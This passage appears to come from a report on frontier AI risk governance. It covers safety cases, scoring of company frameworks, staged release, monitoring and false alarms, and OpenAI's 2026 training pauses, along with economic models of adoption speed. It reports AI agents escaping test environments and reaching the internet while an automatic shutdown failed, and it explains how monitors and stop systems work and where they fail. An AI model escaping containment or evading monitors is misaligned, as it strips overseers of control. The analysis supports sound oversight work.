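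The guidelines are nevertheless quite specific about procedure. According to 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, the written argument must cover how staff train the model to behave well, isolate it and monitor it. Another team member then looks for holes in the argument and gives a separate view of the risk in a dissent report, which the people running the training must answer. Senior leaders, including the heads of research and safety and the chief scientist, review the result, and any one of them can stop the run. The company must also have a plan to pause all affected training at once if somebody later finds a problem that undermines the argument, such as a new security flaw.

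Giving each reviewer a veto makes a dangerous run less likely to go ahead, but it also blocks more safe runs. Suppose each of three reviewers would miss a real danger 30% of the time and wrongly object to a safe run 10% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, all three miss the danger only 2.7% of the time, but at least one objects to a safe run 27% of the time. That tradeoff is worthwhile when allowing a dangerous run would do far more harm than blocking a safe one. The 2.7% figure is probably too low, since reviewers who read the same documents and work for the same company are likely to make some of the same mistakes.

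A safety case can also become mere paperwork. In 2006 a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people aboard. An official review found that the aircraft's safety case had missed serious dangers, largely because the people who prepared it already assumed the aircraft was safe. A dissent report is meant to prevent this mistake, and would probably do so better if someone outside the team wrote it.

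### How twelve companies scored

Stelling and colleagues, who work at the non-profit SaferAI, examined the published frameworks of 12 AI companies in December 2025. They scored each against 65 weighted criteria, which they adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic came first with 34%, Cohere came last with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that copied the best-scoring practices for every criterion would get 54%.

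| Area | Median | Best practices combined |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Reducing risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |

The gap is widest for governance, where companies could copy established practice from other industries. Seven of the 12 companies scored zero for involving internal auditors. Most scored close to zero for looking for dangers they didn't know about, and none reached 25% for saying how much risk they would tolerate. For loss of control, companies mostly described research they hoped to do. Many used phrases such as "may consider" for decisions as important as a pause, so an outsider couldn't tell whether a company had broken a commitment.

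These percentages measure written commitments, and a company may do more or less than it promises. Stelling and colleagues gave credit for having a commitment without judging how good it was, and they admit that scoring involves subjective judgment. The criteria follow the framework by Campos and colleagues, and three of its authors also worked on the evaluation, so companies lost marks partly for not adopting SaferAI's own proposal. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have since revised their frameworks, so the individual scores are also out of date. But the 54% figure is hard for companies to dismiss, because each practice behind it had already been adopted by at least one competitor.

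### Who judges the evidence

AI companies mostly assess their own evidence of safety, whereas drug companies submit theirs to a regulator. The Dukakis Institute complained that OpenAI had set the "Critical" threshold, designed the scale, and done the assessment itself. It praised OpenAI for disclosing so much, including facts against its own interest, but argued that nobody outside the company could compare the result with another developer's.

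OpenAI has responded in two ways. In Lehane (2026), *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, its head of global affairs called for legislation setting mandatory national safety rules based on what models can do. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI announced in November 2026 that METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce would examine its models and safeguards from inside the company. The arrangements cover conflicts of interest, disputes and the right to publish. This is much better than self-assessment, although the assessors depend on the company for access and can't block a release.

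Outside review also depends on employees feeling free to talk to the reviewers. *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* is a letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies from Korbak, Wang and Balesni, whom the company had dismissed a week earlier. Wang had helped lead OpenAI's work on safety cases. The three argued that the dismissals had made colleagues afraid to raise concerns or work closely with outside experts, but acknowledged that other accounts of the events were circulating.

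Legal penalties can depend on the companies' own promises. California can fine a developer up to $1 million each time the developer violates its own framework. As Stelling and colleagues point out, it isn't clear what would count as a violation, and a company that promises little has few commitments it could break.

OpenAI's framework allows leaders to ignore safety advice, so even good advice may have no effect. The Straits Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026) reported that two employees warned top executives months before OpenAI's models escaped from their test environments. According to the report, the executives replied that testing had to move as quickly as possible to meet the release dates. Someone has to make the final decision, though, and leaders can weigh downsides that safety advisers don't see. The September guidelines make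 safety advice harder to ignore by giving the head of safety a veto. They also hold the leader in charge of a training run accountable for its safety case in performance reviews.

### When a rival goes first

OpenAI used to promise not to release any model that posed more than a "medium" risk. Fortune (2025) reported that the company's April 2025 framework allowed it to consider releasing even a "critical" risk model if a rival had already released a similar one. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (OpenAI, 2025) attached conditions. OpenAI would first confirm that the risks in the world had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

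This has some logic, because if anyone can already get dangerous help from one company, another company's refusal protects few people. But the argument is weaker when the rival's model is hosted, since the rival could still withdraw it, and two loosely guarded models give attackers more chances than one. Relative standards can also slip gradually. If one developer blocks 50% of dangerous requests, a second that used to block 95% could drop to 60% and still be more careful than the first. A third could then cite both to justify weakening its own safeguards. Stelling and colleagues found that several companies measure risk relative to competitors, and warned that standards could weaken collectively.

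OpenAI based its release of Astra on the strength of its safeguards and did not rely on this clause.

### If nobody can prove safety

Some critics object that the reversed burden of proof cannot be met. Nobody can test a model for long enough to show that it causes fewer than one disaster in 500,000 years, and no list of threats is complete. The usual reply is that a safety case only has to show, using several kinds of evidence, that a system is safe enough. Regulators approve nuclear plants on this basis, without thousands of years of operating data.

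That reply works if the available evidence can meet the standard. If it cannot, the rule amounts to a ban, and its supporters should defend it as one. A company can also lower the standard until its evidence meets it, but then the burden of proof has hardly moved. It is hard to tell which of these is happening when the company never states how much risk it would accept.

### Whether thresholds have changed decisions

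Anthropic couldn't rule out that Claude Opus 4 had crossed a threshold for help with biological and other weapons of mass destruction. It released the model in May 2025 with stronger protections instead of withholding it.

OpenAI went further with Astra. Once it could not rule out the Critical level, on 7 August 2026, it stopped internal work with the model that didn't meet stricter security requirements. Yet it released Astra only 27 days later, on 3 September. The framework calls for a halt to "further development" at Critical, but OpenAI continued some training and smaller-scale work under tighter controls. The wording arguably permits this, since the halt lasts only until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards, and OpenAI decides when it has done so. OpenAI was already responding to the Hugging Face incident, and had paused some training because of it, so it is hard to tell how much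 of the delay was due to the threshold.

The rules are still easiest to relax for internal use. Under the goal that Anthropic retired in October, the executive responsible for its policy could let staff temporarily use a new model before the company had finished auditing it, and Anthropic expected this would usually happen.

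## Stopping, containing and recovering from failures

A developer that reviews its models carefully will still approve some dangerous ones, and other models may do harm before anyone has reviewed them. Several layers of protection can limit the damage even then, though each comes too late for some failures:

| Layer | Failures it catches | When it is too late |
|---|---|---|
| Limited access | Those that need something the system can't reach | Once the system is past the limits, or when an answer alone does the harm |
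| Staged release | Faults that appear when a few people use the system | After full release, or when one user can do all the harm |
| Monitoring | Misbehaviour that leaves visible signs | When the damage is done before anyone acts on an alert |
| Automatic stopping | Fast failures with a recognisable trigger | Once copies run on machines that the developer doesn't control |
| Emergency coordination | Failures that have spread beyond one company | Once the authorities can't cut off what the system runs on |
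| Recovery | Damage to data, machines and services | For deaths and leaked secrets |

### Limiting what a failure can reach

Containment means limiting what a system can reach, so that a failure stays small. Suppose a company lets an AI agent pay suppliers, but its bank refuses to pay out more than $10,000 a day. If the agent starts paying fraudsters and nobody notices for three days, the company loses at most $30,000, however quickly the agent spends each day's allowance. Most of the other layers depend on a person or program reacting in time, but a limit that is already in place does not.

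Limits also make agents less useful, so users always have a reason to want them loosened. An agent without internet access, for example, can't look anything up. Limits can also have gaps. In August 2026, OpenAI described new network controls for its riskier research work, meant to prevent a breach of a single job or supporting service from being enough to reach the internet. These controls help only if the barriers don't share a flaw.

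Staged release limits how many people a failure can reach, but the first stage can be too small to reveal the fault. Suppose a new model has a fault that seriously harms one user in 10,000. Releasing it to a million people at once would harm about 100 of them. If the developer starts with 1,000 users, there is a 90% chance that none of them encounters the fault and the developer doesn't discover it. With 30,000 users, there is a 95% chance that at least one encounters it, and it harms three people on average.

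The choice of early users also affects which problems a company finds. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were both releasing models to selected partners first. These partners may well find accidental faults, but releasing to them is a poor way to discover misuse, because a company will normally choose partners it trusts.

If a fault appears after release, the developer can restrict the model again. In *Deployment Corrections* (2023), Joe O'Brien, Shaun Ee and Zoe Williams describe how a developer can block particular users, limit how often people use the model, remove features, forbid certain uses, or withdraw the model completely. They advise developers to keep control over access, which rules out publishing the weights, and to get customers to agree to these corrections in advance. A hospital that has built a service on a model,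 for example, needs to know that the developer could withdraw it overnight.

The toolkit reflects the worries of 2023, when the obvious danger was what customers might do with a released model. OpenAI's most serious incidents of 2026 happened during training, testing and internal use, so blocking customers would not have helped. The same tools can work inside a company, but only if it is prepared to cut off its own staff's and experiments' access to a model.

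### Monitoring and false alarms

Monitoring catches what the limits miss, but dangerous behaviour is so rare that even an accurate monitor can raise mostly false alarms. Suppose a monitor checks a million sessions a day, of which ten are dangerous. If it catches 99% of the dangerous sessions and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others, it will raise about 1,000 false alarms and ten real ones. If each alert takes a person half an hour to check, the company needs about 500 hours of work a day, nearly all of it spent on false alarms. People also stop paying attention. Studies of hospital monitors have found that between 72% and 99% of alarms are false, and nurses who hear them all day respond more slowly.

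A more thorough check of the flagged sessions reduces the problem. If it clears 99% of the false alarms and keeps 95% of the real ones, staff see about ten false alarms and nine real ones. OpenAI's monitoring works in stages like this. Detectors inspect a model's internal activity as it produces each token (a word or part of a word), and pass suspicious cases to slower automated investigators that use more computing power. Each extra stage takes time, however, and can discard a real alarm.

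The monitor also has to cover enough of the session. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) says that when a model works alone for hours or days, each step can look acceptable even though the sequence leads to something nobody would approve. OpenAI therefore built a monitor that follows the entire session. It can pause the work and alert the user, who may let the model continue if the alarm was false.

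Monitors that read a model's chain of thought have the weakness already described. Fortune (2026) reported that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, was aware of this weakness and said the company had designed its training to make models less likely to learn to hide their intentions.

### Stopping when in doubt

A fail-safe system goes into a safe state when something breaks, without anyone having to notice the fault or decide what to do about it. On most trains, air pressure holds the brakes off, so a burst hose stops the train. In many nuclear reactors, electromagnets hold the control rods above the core, so a power cut drops the rods in and ends the chain reaction.

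Engineers can apply the same idea to uncertainty, so that a system stops unless someone shows that it is safe to continue. The rule for weighing a wrong release against a wrong delay also works for alarms. If a needless pause in training costs $100,000 and a real breach would cost $50 million, the developer should pause whenever the chance that the alarm is real is above about 0.2%. It should therefore pause even for alerts that are false 99 times in 100. This calculation leaves out the risk that frequent stops may lead people to raise the alarm threshold or switch the system off. OpenAI made the first version of its session monitor deliberately cautious, then adjusted it to interrupt less often. That is sensible if the company checks whether the adjusted monitor still catches real problems.

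Stopping an AI system is not always safe. Pausing a training run mostly delays the company and costs it money, because nobody outside it depends on the run from one hour to the next. But if an AI system balances the supply on a power grid, switching it off could cause a blackout. The operators would need simpler software or trained people to take over, and would have to practise the handover. As more services come to depend on a model, stopping it over a false alarm does more harm, so people will want to be surer that something is wrong before stopping it.

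### OpenAI's three pauses in 2026

OpenAI used several of these layers in 2026. It had built a model to work alone for very long periods, and in May it announced that the model had disproved a geometry conjecture by Paul Erdős. During limited use by its own staff, the company observed unwanted behaviour that its tests had missed. It paused access, built new tests from the failures, trained the model to retain its instructions better and added the session monitor. By July it had restored limited access.

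OpenAI tested the new safeguards by replaying a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more than before, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low in severity. This is encouraging, but it is weaker evidence that the safeguards would catch unfamiliar failures, because OpenAI designed them after studying incidents of this kind.

After the break-in at Hugging Face in July, OpenAI immediately suspended research in which its most capable models could run code or use tools with internet access, and checked each kind of work before letting it resume. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold when it announced this on 18 August.

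In September, OpenAI's monitors detected that a research model had gained limited internet access. Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026) reports that the monitors flagged the breach in 15 minutes, but that the automatic shutdown failed and the model ran for another two and a half hours. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*.

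In all three episodes, models got past limits meant to keep them away from outside systems. California has since sued OpenAI over at least 80 incidents in which its agents escaped test environments, and is asking a court to order safeguards.

Anthropic told Axios that its own guardrails prevent the kind of behaviour that might require such a pause. But the Office of Rep. Lieu's *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), published nine days before that report, mentions recent security incidents involving systems from Anthropic and Meta as well as OpenAI.

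### The new rules, and how long they take

After the August pause, OpenAI set a target of alerting staff within 30 minutes of its monitors detecting worrying activity. For the most serious alerts, the safety, security and research teams then have 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false. If they can't, they are expected to pause the work, though the rule still relies on people to carry it out.

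By November, OpenAI had made more of the process automatic. It trains frontier models without live internet access and has teams of models try to break through the barriers. If a model reaches the internet, the system alerts security staff and pauses the work without waiting for them. A model and its safeguards must also pass one safety review before staff can use the model outside the research environment, and another before public release.

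OpenAI's *Control Room* describes the central system that now tracks research jobs and stops a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a Chinese news report, explains how. The monitors send Control Room the identity of the job to be stopped. The next time that job requests output from the model, software finds that the job no longer has permission and refuses the request. OpenAI is trying to remove the delay, which arises because the software temporarily stores recent permissions. If Control Room breaks down, or someone switches it off or tampers with it, the software refuses all requests from the jobs Control Room covers, which include all frontier research.

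If every step of the August procedure took its full time, stopping a job would take

30 minutes + 30 minutes + 35 seconds

or just over an hour from the first sign of trouble. Something that doubled every 10 minutes would grow 64-fold in that time. Removing the 35 seconds would shorten the total by only 1%, because nearly all the time goes on investigating and deciding. The automatic pause for internet access is therefore the more important improvement. In September the breach lasted at least two hours and 45 minutes, long enough for the same process to grow more than 90,000-fold.

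OpenAI also had an automatic shutdown in place in September, but it didn't work. Control Room's fail-safe design addresses part of that problem, though it can't help if the monitors never raise an alarm. It also can't undo what a model has already done or stop a copy running somewhere else. The best evidence that the design works would come from frequent, unannounced tests on real jobs.

### What a report can do days later

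Governments hear about failures much more slowly. A company that signs the EU's Code of Practice must send a first report on a serious incident within a fixed time of learning that its model was involved:

| Incident | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of weights | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
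| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

California gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, but only 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Even the shorter deadline is almost 2,500 times as long as Control Room's 35 seconds, so no official who reads such a report will be able to stop a fast failure.

Reports can still prevent the next failure, or limit one that is spreading slowly. Nobody can recall copies of stolen model weights, but if the company reports the theft within five days, banks and power companies can fix weaknesses that the model is good at finding. A regulator who receives similar reports from three companies may recognise a shared flaw that each company thought was unique to its own model. If an AI-aided pathogen has killed someone, a report ten days later could still help health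 officials, although an outbreak that doubles every three days would be about ten times larger by then.

Shorter deadlines are feasible when people have prepared for them. American nuclear plants must be able to notify state and local authorities within 15 minutes of declaring an emergency. The first message can be brief, because its purpose is to get other people ready. AI companies could also send a brief alert when model weights are stolen or a model is out of control, and send the full explanation later.

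### Emergencies beyond one company

A failure that spreads to other companies' machines or to other countries needs a response that no developer can organise alone. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, May 2026) proposes a framework for such emergencies. It covers cases in which people have lost control of AI systems and could regain it only at enormous cost or not at all. If they can't regain control, no response plan will help, so only work done beforehand can be useful.

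For failures where people could still regain control, Gruetzemacher separates accidents from adversaries. In an accident, many systems might interact too quickly for people to intervene, as in the flash crash. Automatic circuit breakers suit such accidents because they disconnect the systems from one another, and people can reset the breakers quickly once the cause is clear. An adversarial system works against the people trying to stop it, so responders escalate in deliberate steps and keep each measure in place until they have verified that the threat is gone.

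| Severity | Accident | Adversary |
|---|---|---|
| Up to one data centre | Automatic off switches and human checkpoints | Closer monitoring and isolation of the system |
| Serious restrictions on infrastructure | Shutdowns ordered by regulators, national networks split up | Networks shut down, computing power cut off |
| Widespread emergency shutdown | Several countries disconnect systems together | Power and production shut down |

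The distinction is useful for planning but may be hard to apply during an incident, because responders may not know at first whether they face an accident or an adversary. Quickly resetting the breakers gives an adversary another chance, while escalating in response to an accident may black out a region unnecessarily. Gruetzemacher leaves detection and verification out of the framework, yet the last row depends heavily on them. Shutting down power and production could affect billions of people through the loss of water, food and medical care. He wants extremely high confidence before anyone orders it, but admits that such confidence may not come quickly.

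He considers automatic triggers mostly unsuitable at that level for the same reason. In 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported five incoming American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm. Automatic retaliation would have been a catastrophe. Mistakenly shutting down one company's training jobs is a nuisance by comparison, so shutting down as a precaution is a suitable default for training jobs but not for the national power supply.

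Governments would also need legal authority to order shutdowns. In August 2026 some US lawmakers were increasing their efforts to introduce an "AI Kill Switch" bill. Such authority is of little use unless officials know which data centres matter and whom to call outside working hours, and have practised shutdowns with the operators.

### Getting back to normal

In ordinary IT incidents, responders remove an intruder before they restore the service, and Gruetzemacher applies the same rule to AI. If people lift the emergency measures while a working copy of the AI system survives, the original danger returns. He suggests restarting machines in a restricted "safe mode" while responders check them. Replacing the affected equipment is the surest method, but it would be enormously expensive.

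OpenAI's recovery from the Hugging Face incident was much smaller in scale, but it shows the value of restarting work in a deliberate order. The company first restored a limited and more secure way to run code, then reviewed the remaining work piece by piece. It gave priority to safety and alignment research. A company that restarted its most profitable work first might be running the riskiest jobs while its safety team was still offline.

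People can recover from a large shutdown if they have prepared for it. On 28 April 2025, a chain of failures blacked out almost all of mainland Spain and Portugal in about half a minute. Automatic equipment cut the connection with France, which kept the failure from spreading across Europe, and operators restored nearly all of the supply by the next morning. Many power stations need electricity to start, so grid operators pay some stations to be able to start without it. A blackout lasting weeks would be far worse, because hospitals would run out of generator fuel and water companies might be unable to run their pumps.

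Preparation of this kind also makes a shutdown easier to order, because officials can act on weaker evidence if they expect a day of disruption rather than famine. Gruetzemacher therefore treats stocks of food, medicine and spare power equipment as part of AI safety.

### The case for learning from failure

Some people would rely much more on recovery and much less on preventing particular disasters. The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky made the classic case for this in *Searching for Safety* (1988). He distinguished "anticipation", the attempt to prevent specific dangers, from "resilience", the ability to cope with dangers once they appear and learn from them.

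Wildavsky argued that people are bad at predicting which dangers will materialise. A society that tries to prevent every danger it can think of spends much of its money on the wrong ones, and has less left when something else goes wrong. Wealth, knowledge and flexible organisations help with almost any problem, including those that nobody predicted. He also argued that benefit and harm usually come from the same things. A vaccine may save thousands of people and injure a few. If it must be proven harmless before anyone may try it, nobody benefits from it or learns how to make it safer. Small trials produce small errors, and people use what they learn to avoid larger ones.

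He accepted that prevention makes sense when people can predict a danger well and know what to do about it, but thought that both were seldom true.

Narayanan and Kapoor reach a similar conclusion in *AI as Normal Technology*. They call AI "normal" because they see it as a tool that people can and should keep under control, and they think this doesn't require drastic policies. They also count electricity and the internet as normal, so the word doesn't mean unimportant. Because experts disagree so deeply about where AI is heading, Narayanan and Kapoor prefer policies that would help in many possible futures, such as protecting whistleblowers, reporting incidents, building early-warning systems and helping defenders use AI.

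"AI as Normal Technology" is especially critical of attempts to keep powerful models in a few hands. As training becomes cheaper, governments would have to police ever more people to enforce such a policy. If it did work, much of society would depend on a handful of models, and a flaw in one could affect everybody at once. The paper instead favours putting many defences in the systems through which harm would occur. A model asked to write a persuasive email often has no way to determine whether it is for marketing or fraud, whereas an email service can check the sender, the links and thousands of similar messages.

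Narayanan and Kapoor favour circuit breakers and strict limits on what a system can access, so they largely agree with people who fear catastrophe about containment and automatic stopping. The two sides disagree mainly about whether to restrict models before anyone has shown that those models cause serious harm. Narayanan and Kapoor consider a catastrophic loss of control too speculative to justify such restrictions, though they support research on it.

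### What resilience needs

In 1980, the philosopher Robert Goodin objected to trial and error with nuclear power, arguing that the method is suitable only when people have good reason to expect any errors to be small. Nick Bostrom extended the argument in 2002 to disasters that would end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects, since nobody would be able to learn from the first one.

Suppose each failure teaches a society enough to remove a fifth of the remaining danger. After ten failures, the danger has fallen by 89%. The society has a 99% chance of surviving all ten if one failure in 1,000 is bad enough to destroy it, but only a 35% chance if one in ten is. The society learns the same amount in both cases, so the difference in survival comes from how often failures are fatal. Nobody knows that rate for advanced AI.

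Resilience also requires enough time to respond (the response-time condition) and a means of responding that still works. Hospitals can't treat everyone if an epidemic fills the wards and infects the staff. Security teams can't rebuild a network if the attacker controls the tools they would use. After a loss of control over AI, the systems responders are trying to stop might be the ones they rely on for information and communication.

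These objections don't apply to most AI failures. For a coding assistant that sometimes deletes files, Wildavsky's approach is probably better than demanding proof of safety. The objections are strongest for engineered pandemics and permanent loss of control.

OpenAI's experience in 2026 supports parts of both arguments. The company learned things from small failures that its tests had not revealed, much as Wildavsky would have expected. But the lessons from July and August did not prevent the breach in September. The failures stayed fairly small partly because OpenAI had limited who could use the models and what the models could reach. Learning from small failures therefore depends on prevention to keep them small.

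Resilience can make an irreversible disaster less likely. Gruetzemacher argues that better security could, in some cases, make regaining control very costly rather than impossible. One of his examples is a physical mechanism for shutting off power that only people can operate. Such measures rely on physical limits that even a very capable system can't get round, so nobody has to outthink it. But they have to be in place before the emergency, and they work only while people control the sites.

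### Pandemics and cyberattacks

Defences against pandemics show why prevention and containment work better together. If safeguards on AI models and checks on DNA orders halved the chance of an engineered outbreak, and better public health halved the deaths from one, expected deaths would fall by three quarters.

Several modest measures can together stop an outbreak that none of them could stop alone. Suppose each infected person would normally infect three others on average. Cleaner indoor air alone might halve that to 1.5, and testing and isolation alone might cut it by 40%, to 1.8. The outbreak would keep growing with either measure alone, but the two together would bring the average down to 0.9, and the outbreak would die out. Cleaner air also works before anyone has detected the disease.

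Vaccines also depend on other measures to slow the spread of disease. CEPI, an international organisation that funds vaccine development, wants the world to be able to produce a vaccine within 100 days of identifying a new threat. If cases double every three days, one case could in theory grow to more than the world's population in that time. If other measures stretch the doubling time to 30 days, cases grow only tenfold. Even then, a vaccine can't help people who died before it arrived, so preventing the release of a pathogen is still very valuable.

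In cybersecurity, restricting a model can give defenders a head start. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes the present as a "defender's window", in which AI gives defenders an advantage that may not last. OpenAI has a commercial interest in selling AI to defenders, but the argument is sound if defenders use the time. If security teams patched half of the remaining vulnerable machines each week, a four-week head start would leave about 6% of them exposed when attackers got an equally good model.

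That last 6% could include old equipment that nobody maintains, or machines that can't be switched off for an update. OpenAI lists underfunded maintenance and recovery among problems that have persisted for decades. Prevention won't protect those machines in time, so their owners need backups that an intruder can't reach and a way to work without the machines. A hospital that has practised using paper records can keep treating many patients while technicians rebuild its computers.

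## Slowing development to gain time

Patches, vaccines and safety research take time, and developing the dangerous technology more slowly is one way to gain it, but it is hard to know when to slow down. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge, who studied technology policy at the University of Aston in England, described a dilemma. While a technology is new, people can change it easily, but they don't know its effects well enough to say what needs changing. By the time they know, so many people depend on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive.

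Collingridge recommended developing new technologies in small steps, keeping designs flexible and limiting the damage from mistakes, so that people could learn roughly as fast as the technology changed. He didn't conclude that society should ban them until someone proves them safe.

Whether a slower pace helps depends partly on how people learn about the technology. Economists have modelled two kinds of learning, which can lead to opposite advice. In "learning by waiting", information arrives over time regardless of how much people use the technology, for example from continued laboratory testing. "Learning by use" happens only when people use the technology.

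### Learning by waiting

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model an economy with many sectors, each of which can keep an old, safe technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have very harmful uses, which they call a disaster, and some of the sectors that have switched will then be unable to switch back. People learn about the risk at the same rate however many sectors have switched, and each year without a disaster makes one seem less likely.

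In their numerical example, the chance that a disaster is coming starts at 20%, and if one is coming, it takes 20 years to arrive on average. After 20 quiet years the chance falls to

0.2 × e^(−1) / (0.2 × e^(−1) + 0.8) ≈ 8%

and after 40 it is about 3%. A sector should switch once the immediate gain outweighs the expected loss from being stuck with a harmful technology, so the least dangerous sectors go first. Suppose the new technology adds 0.6 percentage points to annual growth, half of the sectors couldn't switch back, and the damage would be between one and five times a sector's output. Then only about 3% of sectors should have switched after 20 years, but nearly all of them soon after 40.

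If the technology instead adds 1.8 points to growth, full adoption should take almost 60 years. The better technology should spread more slowly for two reasons. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that damage grows with the technology's abilities. Also, when the long-run benefits are enormous, a short delay loses only a small part of them, while an irreversible disaster could lose far more. The result reverses if the damage would be smaller than the technology's output.

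Private firms will switch to the technology too early if they bear only part of the damage. A government could tax its use, or ban it in the most dangerous sectors until enough years have passed without a disaster. The figures of 40 and 60 years are illustrative, and Acemoglu and Lensman warn that their conclusions depend on their assumptions.

### Learning by use

*How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) assumes instead that people discover harm only by using the technology, and that more use makes discovery more likely. Under this assumption, waiting has no quasi-option value because it brings no information.

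Suppose that a technology is worth 10 per period if it is safe and −30 if it is harmful, and that there is a 26% chance that it is harmful. An average period of use is worth 0.74 × 10 − 0.26 × 30 = −0.4, so someone who expected to learn nothing would never use it. But if everyone uses it in the first period, they find out whether it is harmful. If only half do, they have a 50% chance of noticing any harm, and they expand to full use if they notice nothing. The total value over two periods is:

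| | Everyone starts at once | Half start first | Nobody starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| People can stop later | 7 | 3.3 | 0 |
| People can't stop later | −0.8 | 1.35 | 0 |

If people can stop using a technology, using it widely is the best way to learn about it, and what they learn is worth a small expected loss in the first period. If they can't stop, it is best to start small. Gans finds that in irreversible cases, learning by use gives optimists who would otherwise start at full scale a reason to start smaller, and may give pessimists who would otherwise never start a reason to try.

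Using a technology can sometimes be a safer way to learn about its harms than testing it in a laboratory, because laboratories miss harms that depend on how people behave. A test can show that a model writes good essays, but not how students will work after years of relying on it. Early use can also reveal harms while models are weaker, which limits the damage if damage grows with a technology's abilities. OpenAI's tests missed some of its long-running model's unwanted behaviour, which the company noticed only when its own staff used the model.

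Learning by use does not help with dangers that a single user could cause, and it helps little if people discover a harm but have no alternative to switch to. Gans's example is nuclear power, where early designs followed military requirements more than civilian safety. By the time a harm appears, one design may be so far ahead that safer alternatives are no longer practical. Gans therefore suggests that governments fund research into kinds of AI that the market neglects.

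### A speed limit that moves with the evidence

Real developers learn both by waiting and by using their AI systems, and they usually know more than the government does. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) includes both features in one model.

A technology is either beneficial or dangerous, and nobody knows which. At each date a developer decides how far, if at all, to scale it up by developing it further or deploying it more widely, and can never scale it back down. A larger scale helps society if the technology is beneficial and hurts society if it is dangerous. Information about which it is arrives both as the scale grows and as time passes. The developer sees everything the regulator sees, and perhaps more.

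The developer also bears too little of the harm, or keeps too much of the gain. Suppose scaling up is worth +10 to society if the technology is beneficial and −10 if it is dangerous, but the developer bears only half of the harm. Society should stop once the chance of danger passes one half, but the developer won't stop until it passes two thirds.

A regulator could respond with taxes, fixed limits, bans or a mixture. Koh and Sanguanmoo recommend what they call an adaptive speed limit. The regulator caps the technology at the scale it would choose at each date if it controlled the technology itself and had only its own information. The developer can do as it likes below the cap, without paying anything, but can't go above it. The regulator can raise the cap sooner if it gets good news, and holds the cap where it is if the news is bad.

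Their first theorem is that no other rule gives society a better worst-case result than the cap, whatever the developer knows and however its interests differ from society's in the way described. If the developer knows nothing extra, the regulator can't do better than controlling the technology itself, and the cap does at least as well. If the developer knows more and stays below the cap, it has found a reason to be careful, and a reason that is good enough for a developer who bears half of the harm is good enough for society, which bears all of it.

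The second theorem is about whether the regulator will keep to its own rule. A rule can look good at first but later give the regulator a reason to change it, and a developer who expects the change will act accordingly. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that if the technology has a finite number of possible scales, the adaptive speed limit is the only rule that gives the best worst-case guarantee and never gives the regulator a reason to change it. This means that, whatever has happened so far, no replacement rule would be at least as good in every case and better in some.

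Both theorems assume that the developer never knows less than the regulator and is never more cautious than society. A company terrified of lawsuits might break the second assumption. The theorems also assume that the regulator can observe the scale and enforce the cap. The mathematical model includes only one developer, so no competitor can overtake it. A policy that gives the best result in the worst case may also do poorly on average.

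A regulator can't work out what number to choose from the theorems alone, and one with poor information may choose badly. A 2023 open letter asked laboratories to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Koh and Sanguanmoo think the request looks premature in hindsight, arguing that later models had not done significant harm and that building them had taught people a great deal. Their paper dates from June 2026, the month before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

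### Why slower isn't always safer

Extra time can also make a technology less dangerous, but only if somebody uses it for that. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026), an economist at Texas A&M University, studies how much protection a delay has to produce. Gan considers a government that wants to promise both that the risk of catastrophe will never exceed a monthly ceiling and that no milestone in AI development will arrive more than a set number of months late, so that a rival can't overtake.

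The catastrophe in Gan's model is a permanent loss of human control over AI. Its hazard rate is the chance per month that it happens, given that it has not happened yet, and this has two sources:

- State hazard is the danger of running a model of a given ability. It builds up with every month that the model is in use.
- Step hazard is the danger of advancing to a stronger model whose properties nobody knows yet. It builds up with each gain in ability, however long that gain takes.

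If h is the state hazard per month, k is the step hazard per unit of ability gained, v is the speed of progress and S is the stock of safety knowledge, then

hazard rate = (h + k × v) × e^(−S)

Suppose a developer takes two years instead of one to make an advance. It runs models for twice as long, so the total state hazard roughly doubles, while the total step hazard stays the same. Unless the extra year adds to S, going slower makes a catastrophe more likely. In one of Gan's calculations, a developer cuts capability research from 50% of its computing power to 7.7%. If safety research achieves nothing, this raises the risk of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points.

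A complete pause can reduce the total state hazard if it comes early, while models are still fairly safe. The developer's computing power keeps growing during the pause, so the developer can then pass through the later, more dangerous stages faster. But this assumes that step hazard doesn't get worse when progress speeds up.

### From 75% to 8%

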